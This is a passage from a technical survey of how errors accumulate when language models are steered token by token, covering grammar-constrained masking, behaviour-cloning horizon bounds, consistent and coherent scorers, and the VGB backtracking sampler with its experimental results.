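### Why a small average error is not enough

Both examples assume that the scorer is within a fixed factor of the truth on every prefix, but ordinary training guarantees only a small average error on the base model's prefixes. In an appendix, Rohatgi and colleagues show that this guarantee is too weak for any sampling method to work.

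Their construction works for any even length, and this example uses 40 binary digits. The base model generates all texts with equal probability, and the outcome score is zero unless the first 20 digits are all 0. About a million texts pass this test. One of them, whose last 20 digits form a secret sequence, scores just over 1, and each of the others scores about one millionth. The secret text therefore has a probability of about one half in the target distribution, roughly the same as all the others combined.

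The scorer is exact for the first 20 digits. After that, it gives a score of one millionth to every prefix that begins with 20 zeros, whether or not the prefix follows the secret sequence. Its scores therefore contain no information about the secret. A sampler that relies on them can only guess, and for some secret sequences its chance of writing the right text is at most one in a million.

The scorer looks almost perfect, however, when measured on the base model's own prefixes. It never overrates anything, and the ratio of true value to score averages less than 1.000001 at every position. Only about one in a million of the base model's texts begins with 20 zeros, so what happens after that beginning hardly affects the average. But every text from the target begins that way. At the last digit, the average excess of the ratio over 1 rises from about one millionth on the base model's texts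 to about 500,000 on the target's. This is an increase by the full factor of 1/Z, so the worst case described earlier for moving from one set of prefixes to the other can occur.

This is drift without any earlier mistake, since the scorer is exact for the first 20 steps.

Keeping the scorer's error small on every prefix is also insufficient if the error is measured as an absolute difference rather than a ratio. Suppose that exactly one text of 40 binary digits succeeds. A correct prefix of 20 digits has a true value of about one millionth, because the base model would still have to guess the other 20. Suppose the scorer gives zero to every prefix of up to 20 digits and the exact value to longer ones. Its error is never larger than one millionth, but it gives no guidance for the first half of the text, and only about one first half in a million leads to a score above zero. Any method that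 uses this scorer would need on the order of a million attempts.

Halving every outcome score halves the absolute error but leaves the task and the target unchanged, so the absolute error has no fixed meaning. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest measuring the error as a fraction of Z, the base model's average outcome score. If the error is at most a fraction ε of Z on every prefix, adding εZ to every score produces a scorer whose ratios to the true value are accurate on average over the target's prefixes. The added constant matters because it keeps a continuation possible when a score of zero would have ruled it out for good. This remedy requires a good estimate of Z, and when success is rare the error must be very small. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, an ε of 0.1 means an error of at most one ten-millionth.

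A scorer can be accurate on good text and still steer badly, because it must also score the bad continuations next to that text correctly. In one example, the mean squared error of the logarithm of the score is small on both the base model's prefixes and the target's. Half of the target's texts begin with 0 and then almost always follow a secret sequence. The scorer rates every prefix that begins with 0 as if it had followed the sequence. These scores are right for nearly all the prefixes the target produces. They are badly wrong only for prefixes that have left the sequence, which the target almost never produces. But steering requires comparing the right digit with the wrong one, and the scorer gives both the same high score.

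These results show that when success is rare, a scorer's low error on held-out samples from the base model is no evidence that it is accurate on steered prefixes. They don't show how often trained scorers fail, because all these constructions rely on a secret that nobody could guess, and language is more regular.

### Exact validity checks also distort the text

Some systems steer with a check that makes no mistakes. Developers often need output in a strict format, such as a database query, which they can define with a formal grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual method. At each step, a parser reads the prefix and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder removes all other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and chooses from the allowed tokens. This process, called masking,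 ensures that every finished text has the right format.

Masking does not ensure that the texts have the right probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that masking is stepwise steering with a very crude scorer, which gives a prefix 1 if it can still become valid and 0 if it cannot. The true value is the probability that the base model will complete the prefix validly. As *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, the mask allows a token if any valid completion exists, however improbable such completions are.

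In an example with invented numbers, a form accepts only the answers "Germany" and "France". The base model begins with the token "German" 80% of the time and with "France" 20%. After "German" it usually stops, because the word is already complete as a nationality, and it adds the "y" only 2% of the time. After "France" it always stops.

| Answer | Base probability of the whole answer | Share in the target distribution | Share with masking |
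|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 7% | 80% |
| France | 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.200 | 93% | 20% |

Masking keeps "German" because a valid answer begins that way, and then forces the "y". The check's score of 1 for "German" is correct as a judgement about the grammar but 50 times too high as an estimate of the true value. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes this as checking whether a prefix has been grammatical so far and ignoring its future. In that paper's example, the base model gives 17 valid strings equal probability, so each should appear 1/17 of the time, but masking makes some more frequent than others. If, for instance, one of two equally probable first tokens led to a single valid string and the other led to sixteen, masking would produce the single string half the time.

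The definitions in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) show how the distortion depends on length. At each step, masking divides the probability of the chosen token by the total probability of all the allowed tokens, so the probability of a whole text is its base probability divided by the product of these totals. In the target distribution, the divisor is the same for every valid text. Masking therefore favours texts along which the base model gave more probability to tokens that the grammar forbids. If two valid texts of 100 tokens have the same base probability, but the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.9 at each step of the first and 0.8 at each step of the second, masking makes the second text about 130,000 times more probable than the first.

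Here too the error accumulates, even though the scorer has no training error. This does not happen with every constraint. In the three-letter example, a check that forbids *c* leaves a total probability of 2/3 after every prefix, so the divisors are equal and masking samples exactly from the target. The check still overrates early prefixes by a factor of (3/2)^(H−h), but it overrates all the permitted candidates equally.

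The bias can be visible in ordinary prose. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, write 32-token English sentences without the letter "e". Masking can lead a sentence to a point where nearly every natural next word contains an "e", and then force an unnatural one. In pairwise comparisons of coherence, GPT-4o-mini preferred sentences from VGB, the researchers' backtracking sampler, to those from masking. A larger Qwen model also gave the masked sentences lower probabilities on average.

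To remove the bias while still writing from left to right, a system needs the probability that each allowed token will lead to a valid text. *GrammarRL* notes that computing this exactly is generally impractical. A system can instead estimate it with a learned scorer, but that scorer introduces its own errors at every step.

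## The case that length alone does not amplify error

The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate per step, e, as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how large the error can be after behaviour cloning on n complete demonstrations. If the error rate per step falls as the demonstrations get longer, a longer task need not be harder to imitate.

### Counting whole demonstrations instead of steps

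Suppose an expert always takes the same action in the same state, and a candidate model departs from the expert somewhere in a share q of demonstrations. If q is 1%, each new demonstration has a 1% chance of revealing a difference, so the probability that the candidate fits 500 demonstrations perfectly is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. For a given q, this probability doesn't depend on the length of the demonstrations. If the class contains M candidates, including the expert's own policy, then with high probability every candidate that fits all n demonstrations has a q of at most about ln(M)/n.

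The same q limits how much reward the learner loses when it acts alone. The learner stays in the expert's states until its first departure, so it is as likely to depart at some point on its own runs as on the expert's. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and R, the learner loses at most Rq on average.

The older analysis uses e instead of q, which makes its bound looser by a factor of H. For a given q, e ranges from q/H, if each bad run contains one wrong action, to q, if every action in a bad run is wrong. The older analysis first bounds e by about ln(M)/n, which allows for errors that cluster in a few runs. It then multiplies by H, which is necessary only if the errors are spread out, one to a run. Errors can't be both clustered and spread out, but the analysis allows for both and gets a bound of RH ln(M)/n, or H² ln(M)/n if every step is worth up to 1.

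Foster and colleagues prove a bound without the extra factor for logarithmic loss, the standard training loss for language models. This loss adds up, over all steps of all demonstrations, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. Probabilities multiply along a demonstration, so minimising the loss means choosing the model that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then loses at most

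8R ln(2M/δ)/n.

For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the newer bound is 0.014 at every horizon. The older bound exceeds 1 at about 600 steps, even without its constants.

Besides the limit on total reward, two conditions matter: the class must contain the expert, and M must not grow with the horizon. The second is plausible when the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If each step has its own model, chosen from M₁ candidates, there are M₁^H combinations, and the logarithm of that number grows with H. The table omits constants.

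| | Shared parameters | Separate model for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R ln(M)/n | HR ln(M₁)/n |
| Each step worth up to 1 | H ln(M)/n | H² ln(M₁)/n |

Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared parameters, no method, interactive or not, can beat a loss of order H/n on every problem where each step is worth up to 1, even if any single mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1. They also show that interaction can still help on some problems. In one two-step task, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to correct afterwards, so DAgger succeeds after a few episodes while cloning needs a large dataset.

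Text differs from these tasks because neither human writers nor the target distribution always choose the same next token. The guarantee is weaker for experts whose choices are random, since the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations. If the whole text receives a single outcome score, the guarantee still doesn't depend on the text's length, H. For quantities that add up along the text, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total error fixed grows with H² in the worst case, and interacting with the expert doesn't help.

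Counting candidates also gives too loose a bound for large networks. A network with 100 million 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the first bound drops below 1 only after about nine billion demonstrations. For real language models, support for the claim that length alone does not amplify error has to come mainly from experiments.

### Must errors per token doom long outputs?

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and colleagues note that some researchers, including LeCun (2023), have speculated that compounding error fundamentally limits models that predict one token at a time. In the simplest form of the argument, a model with accuracy p at each step has a p^H chance of finishing H steps without a mistake, and this chance goes to zero as H grows.

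The arithmetic is correct, but it holds p, the error rate per step, constant. Demonstrations ten times as long contain ten times as many steps to learn from, and under the conditions above p can fall to a tenth. The chance of no mistake is 95% both for 100 steps at an error rate of 0.0005 and for 1,000 steps at 0.00005.

The theorem compares two learners, each trained on demonstrations as long as the output it has to produce. It offers no guarantee for outputs longer than the training texts. A trained model's weights are fixed, and it has more chances to go wrong in a longer output. The theorem refutes the claim that long outputs must fail, but a developer can't infer from it that a particular model will stay accurate at ten times its usual length.

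### What happened when the tasks got longer

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training a new imitator for every horizon. Each imitator had the same architecture as the expert network, so the class of possible imitators contained the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most 1 at every horizon.

Two of the tasks do not change in difficulty as they get longer: Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to keep walking, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. As runs grew from 50 to 500 steps with the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator's loss relative to the expert stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell in BeamRider. The researchers suggest that this is because longer runs contain more examples of the same skill.

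The other two tasks gave less support. In a small driving game with obstacles, the loss rose slightly with the horizon. In the language task, a small transformer received the beginning of a string of three kinds of brackets and had to close them all correctly in exactly H symbols. The loss clearly rose with the horizon, although the paper's introduction describes the language results as largely independent of it. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the task, since longer strings need a more complex expert. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms of the expert network's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew with H, much more for brackets than for driving. The explanation fits the theory but relies on a proxy for complexity. It also limits how useful the theory is for text, because longer proofs and stories usually have more to keep track of, so complexity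 tends to grow with length.

Even a suitable class and plentiful data may not be enough. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, also trained imitators for Walker2d, using 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps and a class that contained the expert. The cloning loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward over complete runs swung widely, sometimes from one update of the weights to the next. The swings persisted when every update used fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Random noise in the updates caused them, and the feedback from each action to the next state amplified that noise. Averaging the weights over recent updates removed much of the swings. A preliminary study found similar effects in language generation.

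These results don't contradict the theorem. The walker's actions are continuous, so even a slightly inaccurate network differs from the expert at every step, which makes q equal to 1 and leaves the bound guaranteeing nothing. Exact agreement is possible with tokens because they are discrete. But a developer who tracks only the loss per step could still miss large differences between two checkpoints over a long text.

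### When no model in the class is right

The argument for horizon independence fails when the model class is misspecified, meaning that none of its models matches the target exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance, which sums (√P(y) − √Q(y))² over all texts y and runs from 0 to 2. Its square root limits how much an outcome score between 0 and 1 can drop. They show that when the best model in the class has squared distance ε² from the target, training with logarithmic loss can return a model whose squared distance is of order ε²H, capped at a constant, where H is the horizon.

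An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The target generates an opening symbol, which takes a rare value in one text out of 1,000 and a common value in the rest, and then H fair binary digits. The class has two models that both get the opening right. Model A is perfect after the common opening, but after the rare one it gives one of the two digits a probability of 0.9 at every step. Model B gives that digit a probability of 0.51 at every step after either opening. Model A errs only after the rare opening, so its total variation distance from the target never exceeds 0.001. Model B's distance is about 0.08 at 100 digits, 0.25 at 1,000 and 0.68 at 10,000.

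Yet model B has the lower logarithmic loss at every length. Averaged over all texts, its excess loss is 0.0002 per digit, compared with about 0.0005 for model A. The loss adds up model A's errors over every digit of the rare bad texts, though further errors hardly make a text a worse sample once it has gone wrong. An outcome score ranks model A above model B.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a statistical method called the ρ-estimator keeps the error within a constant factor of the best model's, whatever the horizon H. But it requires a search nested inside another search, which makes it impractical for large models. Another method needs less computation. It smooths the logarithmic loss and adds a validation step, which removes the worst failures, but the factor still grows roughly in proportion to H, and the method needs the expert's probabilities at each step.

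The researchers also looked for a compromise, using models that compute token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this class can reduce the growth substantially below a power of H. With a vocabulary of two symbols, however, an algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant K and still run in polynomial time. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026), which measures error by KL divergence over whole texts, also finds a lower bound of order H for any method that must choose its answer from the class.

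### Why a consistent scorer does not accumulate error

For a scorer, the property that corresponds most closely to a correct account of whole texts is consistency. If v(prefix) is the score of a prefix, the proof that a consistent scorer's errors don't accumulate takes three steps:

1. Stepwise steering gives token t the probability p(t | prefix) × v(prefix + t) / S, where S is the sum of p(t | prefix) × v(prefix + t) over all tokens.
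2. S is the base-model average of the extensions' scores, which for a consistent scorer equals v(prefix).
3. Over a whole text, the intermediate values cancel, and the probability of writing y is p(y) × v(y) / v(empty prefix).

Steering therefore samples exactly from the base model's distribution reweighted by v(y) instead of the real outcome score r(y). All of the error comes from the difference between v(y) and r(y) on finished texts.

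Suppose again that every score is within a factor κ of the true value. The steered probability of any text is then within a factor κ² of its target probability. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude in their paper on backtracking that the total variation distance is at most √(2 ln κ), which does not depend on H. The tighter inequality used earlier for single steps can be applied once to the whole text, which gives a bound of ½ ln κ. For κ = 1.1, this bound is 0.048 at any length. The inconsistent scorer in the three-letter example had the same κ, but its distance reached 0.98 at 10,000 letters.

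A consistent scorer can still be badly wrong. One that favours *a* over *b* by 10% at every step must score a finished text of 100 *a*'s about 13,800 times as high as one of 100 *b*'s, so its κ is at least 117. Developers can easily find such an error by comparing scores with real outcomes on finished texts. The same comparison would show errors of no more than 10% in the inconsistent scorer. The bound is independent of H only if κ doesn't grow with the length of the text.

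One way to obtain consistency is to build it in. Train a second language model, m, to write the desired texts, and define

v(prefix + t) = v(prefix) × m(t | prefix) / p(t | prefix).

The average over t is v(prefix), because the probabilities from m sum to one. Steering with this scorer reproduces m exactly, so the guarantees for logarithmic loss apply if m is trained on samples of the target and its model class contains the target. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why scorers of this form guided individual tokens better than scorers trained by regression in experiments by Liu and others (2024). The denominator must be the base model being steered, because a ratio of two small models is generally not consistent with a larger one.

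### Why regression does not deliver consistency

A scorer trained by regression would be consistent if it fitted the true value perfectly. An imperfect scorer may be inconsistent, because the training loss compares each prefix's score with the outcome of its own text and doesn't tie that score to the average over the prefix's extensions. In the earlier "Do you" example, the scorer rated "prefer" at 0.88 instead of 0.80. This raises the average over the three extensions to 0.424, but the scorer could still rate "Do you" at exactly 0.40.

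When a prefix scores 0.40 but its extensions' scores average 0.424, stepwise steering divides by 0.424 at that step. A consistent scorer would give a whole text y the probability p(y) × v(y) / v(empty prefix), where p is the unsteered probability and v is the score. Stepwise steering multiplies this by the ratio of the prefix's score to the average of its extensions' scores at every step, which is 0.40/0.424 in this example. If the ratios scatter around 1, they partly cancel. If they are all 1.01 over a 500-token text, the text becomes about 145 times too probable, even if its final score is exactly right.

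### Reward models trained for coherence over time

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to give meaningful scores throughout a response. A standard reward model learns only from its score at the last token. Nikulkov added one penalty for the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and another for the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores. In both, the later score is a fixed target, so training moves the earlier score towards it. Ideally, each score becomes the average final score of responses that begin the same way.

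The models learned from about 80,000 pairs of responses, with a tenth of the pairs held out. The table shows how often they gave the better response in a held-out pair the higher score, first for complete responses and then for only the first half of each. The last column is for a scorer defined by a probability ratio, like the built-in construction above.

| Starting model | Standard | With coherence penalties | Probability ratio |
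|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% / 48.0% | 84.2% / 63.5% | 78.2% / 73.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% / 52.0% | 90.4% / 74.3% | 83.0% / 77.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 93.6% / 88.9% | 82.6% / 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 92.5% / 84.7% | 84.4% / 79.8% |

The standard models' accuracy was close to chance at the halfway point, and the penalties improved it at every model size without a meaningful loss on complete responses. The paper's headline gain, from 50% to 88.9%, combines a typical starting figure with the best result. For the largest model, the gain starts from 60.1%. The penalties need careful weighting. With Llama, raising the weight on the first penalty from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy on complete responses from 92.7% to 72.8%. The ratio-based scorers did well on half responses but were clearly worse on complete ones, so they were consistent by construction but had a larger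 error in v(y).

Nikulkov also tried the method on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A version trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 on average, compared with 43.2 for the best ratio-based scorer. The strongest verifier trained on labelled steps scored 78.3.

The resulting scorers are only approximately coherent. If a score were exactly the average final score, the remaining error would be uncorrelated with it, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation. This kind of coherence also differs from the consistency in the proof in two ways. First, it averages over the responses in the training data, whereas the proof requires an average over the base model's own completions. Second, steering often uses the exponential of the reward, whose average differs from the exponential of the average reward. For example,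 if a prefix leads equally often to rewards of 0 and 4, a coherent reward model scores it 2, and e² is about 7.4. Steering with β = 1 requires the average of e⁰ and e⁴, which is about 27.8. Nikulkov used the models for ranking, error detection and reinforcement learning but did not test stepwise steering, so it is still unknown whether approximate coherence slows the accumulation of error.

### Training on one set of prefixes and steering on another

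The theorem of Foster and colleagues relies on demonstrations from the expert. For steering, the equivalent is texts from the target distribution. When the outcome score is 0 or 1, a developer can collect these texts by sampling from the base model and discarding the failures, but this is slow when the base model's success rate, Z, is small.

Suppose instead that a consistent scorer learns from all of the base model's texts, and let η be its average absolute error on finished ones. The weights p(y) × v(y) and p(y) × r(y) then differ by η in total. After rescaling both sets to sum to one, the total variation distance between them is at most η/Z. This improves on an inconsistent scorer because the change of distribution multiplies the error by 1/Z only once for the whole text, and no further error accumulates. With a success rate of 30% and an average error of 0.01, the distance is at most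 0.033, whether the text has 50 tokens or 5,000.

But length can still matter indirectly, by changing Z. If about half of all texts are formal at any length, Z doesn't change with length, and the claim that length alone does no harm holds. In the three-letter example, however, doubling the length squares Z. At 32 letters, the average error must be about one ten-millionth to guarantee a distance below 0.05. Correct proofs and long programs may be closer to the three-letter example, since each additional step gives the base model another chance to fail.

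*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that learn single skills and then have to chain them. It bounds the total error by the error on single skills multiplied by a coverage factor, which is the largest ratio between how often a situation is expected to come up along the chain and how often it came up in training. Over a chain of T steps, the expected counts sum to T and the training frequencies sum to 1, so the factor is at least T. The paper proves that any bound of this kind must depend on the chain's length, even for simple chains.

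Nikulkov's experiments give some idea of how accurate coherent scores are on unfamiliar text. On half responses from one preference dataset, a model trained on the same dataset was right 84.6% of the time, and models trained on two other datasets were right 66.5% and 71.4% of the time. On complete responses, the figures were 92.1%, 73.4% and 83.1%. Coherence thus made the halfway scores only about as robust as the final ones. Steering is a harsher test than a change of dataset, because it favours prefixes that the scorer overrates.

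## The case that decoding without revision is at fault

Stepwise steering accumulates no error when the scorer is consistent, but training by regression does not produce consistent scorers. Rohatgi and colleagues keep the imperfect scorer and change the sampler. Their procedure, value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB), works like stepwise steering except that at any step it may delete the last token instead of adding another.

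### A random walk over prefixes

All possible prefixes form a tree. The empty prefix is the root, every prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the finished texts are the leaves. Stepwise steering travels straight down from the root to a leaf, while VGB wanders down and up. If v is the scorer's value, VGB weights the moves from a prefix like this:

- Adding token t has weight p(t | prefix) × v(prefix + t), as in stepwise steering.
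- Deleting the last token has weight v(prefix).

VGB rescales the weights to sum to one and draws a move with those probabilities. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the walk also stays where it is half the time, a technical device that ensures it converges. The walk runs for a fixed number of steps and restarts if it does not end at a finished text.

The weight for deleting is the prefix's own score, and the total weight for extending the prefix is the average score of its extensions. With a consistent scorer the two are equal, so the walk goes back half the time. It goes back more often when the extensions score lower on average than the prefix, which lets VGB use late information. In the earlier example of a scorer that is one step late, stepwise steering chose 0 and 1 equally often. VGB also adds them equally often, but it then deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a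 1 with probability 0.41.

### Why errors on unfinished texts cancel

Suppose a base model writes two letters, each *a* or *b* with equal probability, and every text succeeds except *ab*. The true value of the prefix *a* is then 0.5, and that of *b* is 1. The scorer swaps these values, giving 1 to *a* and 0.5 to *b*, but it scores finished texts correctly.

| Text | Outcome score | Target | Stepwise steering | VGB in the long run, finished texts only |
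|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *ab* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *ba* | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| *bb* | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

From the root, VGB moves to *a* twice as often as to *b*, like stepwise steering. But at *a*, deleting has weight 1 and continuing to *aa* has weight 0.5, so the walk turns back two times out of three, compared with one time in three at *b*.

The cancellation is exact in a tree of any size. Multiplying all the weights at each prefix by the base model's probability of that prefix leaves the probabilities of the moves unchanged. It also gives the link between a prefix and its extension c the same weight in both directions, p(c) × v(c). A random walk on a network of such two-way links spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A finished text y has only one link, with weight p(y) × r(y) if its score is exact, so VGB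 visits finished texts in their target proportions. The scores of unfinished texts affect only how long the walk spends on them and how quickly it converges.

If the final scores are wrong too, VGB samples from the base model's distribution reweighted by v(y). A consistent scorer with the same final scores would give the same distribution without VGB's extra computation.

The method generalises a 1989 algorithm by Sinclair and Jerrum, which uses approximate counts of a problem's solutions to sample them almost uniformly at random. The true value of a prefix replaces the count.

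### What the theorems promise

The stronger of two theorems assumes that final scores are exact and that every other score is within a factor κ of the true value. The walk then needs on the order of

H² × κ⁴ × log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring further logarithmic factors, for its finished texts to come within a total variation distance δ of the target. With stepwise steering, the scorer's error sets a floor on the distance. With VGB, the distance can be as small as one likes, and a smaller δ costs little. A run ends at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8κH), so the total cost with restarts grows with H³. Making the walk linger at finished texts reduces this to H².

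The H² arises because, with a consistent scorer, the walk is equally likely to move up or down. Such a walk takes H² moves on average to get H levels down, which is 289 moves for 17 tokens and a million for 1,000, even if the scorer is perfect. The κ⁴ accounts for bottlenecks. If the scorer underrates the entrance to a branch and overrates its interior, the walk rarely enters the branch and, once inside, rarely leaves.

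The factor κ⁴ is about 1.5 at κ = 1.1 and 16 at κ = 2. But the theorem rules out errors that grow with length only if κ does not grow with length. With the inconsistencies of 5% per step discussed earlier, κ can reach 130 at 100 steps, which makes κ⁴ nearly 300 million. So VGB's guarantee is compatible with Zhu and Lu's proof that the worst case requires exponential computation.

The other theorem assumes that, at each position, the ratio of score to true value and its inverse both average at most 1 + ε over the target's prefixes. Final scores need not be exact, and the error at individual prefixes needs no separate limit. After a number of steps of order H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, VGB writes every text at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times as often as the target does, except for texts that together make up a share δ of the target. For 100 tokens and ε = δ = 0.1, that means at least once for every 58,000 times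 the target does. This gap is large, but it grows only in proportion to the length, whereas the corresponding gap for stepwise steering can grow exponentially. A developer who can check finished texts can nearly match the target's average reward by drawing a number of samples proportional to H and keeping the best.

The H⁵ factor makes the algorithm as stated impractical for long texts, and Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise it. The assumption is also hard to check because it concerns the target's prefixes rather than the base model's.

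### Bracket completion

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished text, which saves time but can bias the output. In the two-letter example, the first finished text is *aa* half the time, compared with one third under the target and two thirds under stepwise steering. The walk takes 4.5 moves on average to reach a finished text, while stepwise steering takes two.

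The main test uses strings of round and square brackets, which must close in the right order. The researchers trained a small transformer on strings of 32 brackets, about 80% of them square. They then gave it an unusual beginning of 16 round brackets, and it completed the string correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of these attempts. Each method then generated 3,000 completions without access to an exact check. The number of steps is the number of moves in the walk or, for block methods, the total number of tokens in all the candidates.

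| Method | Correct | Distinct correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Stepwise steering | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates, 8-token blocks | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| Random choice by score among 32 candidates, 8-token blocks | 69.3% | 132 | 544 |

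Stepwise steering and VGB used the same scorer, so the rise from 58.0% to 93.2% shows that the scores contained information that stepwise steering did not use. Further measurements suggest that this information was in the scores that came after a mistake. On one beginning, stepwise steering most often made its first fatal mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 steps, and the average score dropped soon afterwards, when stepwise steering could no longer undo the mistake.

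Whether 393 steps are worthwhile depends on the purpose. For a single correct answer, best-of-8 takes fewer steps and is more accurate, though its 3,000 completions contained only 18 different correct answers. If an exact check is available, repeating stepwise steering until a completion passes takes about 29 steps per correct answer. Discarding the base model's failures takes about 607 steps and samples exactly from the target. VGB needs about 422 steps per correct answer, so on strings this short it saves less than a third of the steps that exact method takes.

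VGB's real advantage should therefore be in the distribution of its answers. To test this, the researchers chose 12 unusual beginnings, supplied exact final scores, and compared the positions of opening brackets in each method's output with those in samples from the target. VGB had a smaller error than stepwise steering on every beginning, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. It took 416 steps on average, while discarding failures took 604 and was slower on ten of the 12 beginnings.

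### Longer horizons and ordinary text

If revision prevents errors from accumulating, its advantage should grow with text length. In the three-letter task, the researchers trained scorers from scratch for texts of five to ten letters. VGB had a smaller KL divergence from the target than stepwise steering, and the gap widened as texts got longer. With 10,000 training texts, the number of steps VGB took grew roughly with H², as the theory predicts. With fewer training texts, it could grow much faster.

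The difference was greatest in the odd-or-even task described earlier, where the scorer gets its information late. Each block of four or five binary digits ends with a digit that shows whether the block has failed. If the scorer recognises a failure only from that last digit, stepwise steering has a 50% chance of getting each block right, or about one in a thousand over ten blocks. VGB can go back one digit and try again. It found successful texts faster even when measured by running time, and its lead grew with the number of blocks. But it led only during the part of training after the scorer had learned the easy positions and before it had learned the hard ones. Once the scorer had learned both, VGB had little left to revise.

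The gains were smaller on ordinary language models. In one task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The researchers used exact final scores and compared the lengths of the lists in the test cases with those in the target. The error was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for stepwise steering, a difference of about two standard errors. The methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the lists and the share of distinct answers.

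The scorer in this task was a small network that took as input the base model's hidden states (its internal representations), averaged over all tokens written so far. With this scorer, VGB also produced valid test cases more often than stepwise steering. That advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the last token's hidden state. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this state may mostly reflect recent tokens. If the score no longer reflects an earlier mistake, it does not make the walk more likely to go back and revise it.

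Writing sentences without the letter "e" needs no trained scorer. Every prefix without an "e" gets the score α^(H−h), where h is its length and α is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5. The constant doesn't affect stepwise steering, because all allowed candidates get the same score, but it controls how often VGB goes back. If the allowed next tokens have a total probability q, VGB deletes the last token with probability α/(α + q). At α = 0.2, this is 20% when q is 0.8 and 80% when q is 0.05, so VGB is more likely to go back where masking would force an unnatural word. VGB's advantage over masking in average log-probability per token broadly grew as the length rose from 8 to 32 tokens. GPT-4o-mini preferred VGB's sentences more often at 16 tokens than at 8, after which the rate levelled off.

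### Momentum

Most of VGB's moves undo each other. A variant with momentum, based on work by Hayes and Sinclair (2010), keeps the walk moving in one direction until it switches modes, only adding tokens in writing mode and only removing them in deleting mode. In its full form, it switches from writing to deleting only where the prefix's score exceeds the average score of its extensions, with a probability proportional to the difference. With a consistent scorer it never switches to deleting, so it deletes tokens only in response to inconsistency in the scores.

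In the bracket task, momentum cut the number of steps from 393 to 78 and slightly raised accuracy. But the positions of the opening brackets matched the target's no better than with stepwise steering. Rohatgi and colleagues see a possible trade-off between speed and fidelity.

Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026), in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, prove that for a text of H tokens, momentum reduces the average time to the first finished text from order H² to order H if the scorer is accurate enough. The permitted relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/H, so at 1,000 tokens it is on the order of a tenth of a percent. Their models start from a fully masked text and fill in positions in any order, and their version of VGB can mask any position again. The table shows the percentage of outputs that succeed. A Sudoku output succeeds if the grid is valid, a molecule or DNA sequence if it reaches a quality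 that only about 5% of unsteered outputs reach, and a protein if it accurately fits a required structure.

| Task | Unsteered | Steering without revision | Best of 16 | VGB | VGB with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.9 | 86.9 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Molecules | 3.2 | 39.1 | 41.0 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
| DNA | 4.1 | 5.8 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 70.5 |
| Proteins | 8.7 | 15.0 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 82.0 |

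Revision improved on steering without revision in every task, but steering without revision makes only a single pass and so uses much less compute. At a budget matched to best-of-16, plain VGB beat best-of-16 only on molecules, while VGB with momentum beat it on every task. In Sudoku, plain VGB did slightly worse than no steering at all. The scorer there checked only whether any rule had been broken so far, and a grid can pass this check even when it can no longer be solved. Such a grid has a true value of 0 but a score of 1, so no finite κ bounds the error and the theorem does not apply.

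### Several texts at once

Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, offer another way to recover from bad choices. These are the parallel methods that Golowich and colleagues studied, and they repeat three operations on a set of unfinished texts:

1. The base model adds a token to each text.
2. Each text gets a weight, its new score divided by its previous one.
3. The procedure draws a new set of the same size in proportion to the weights.

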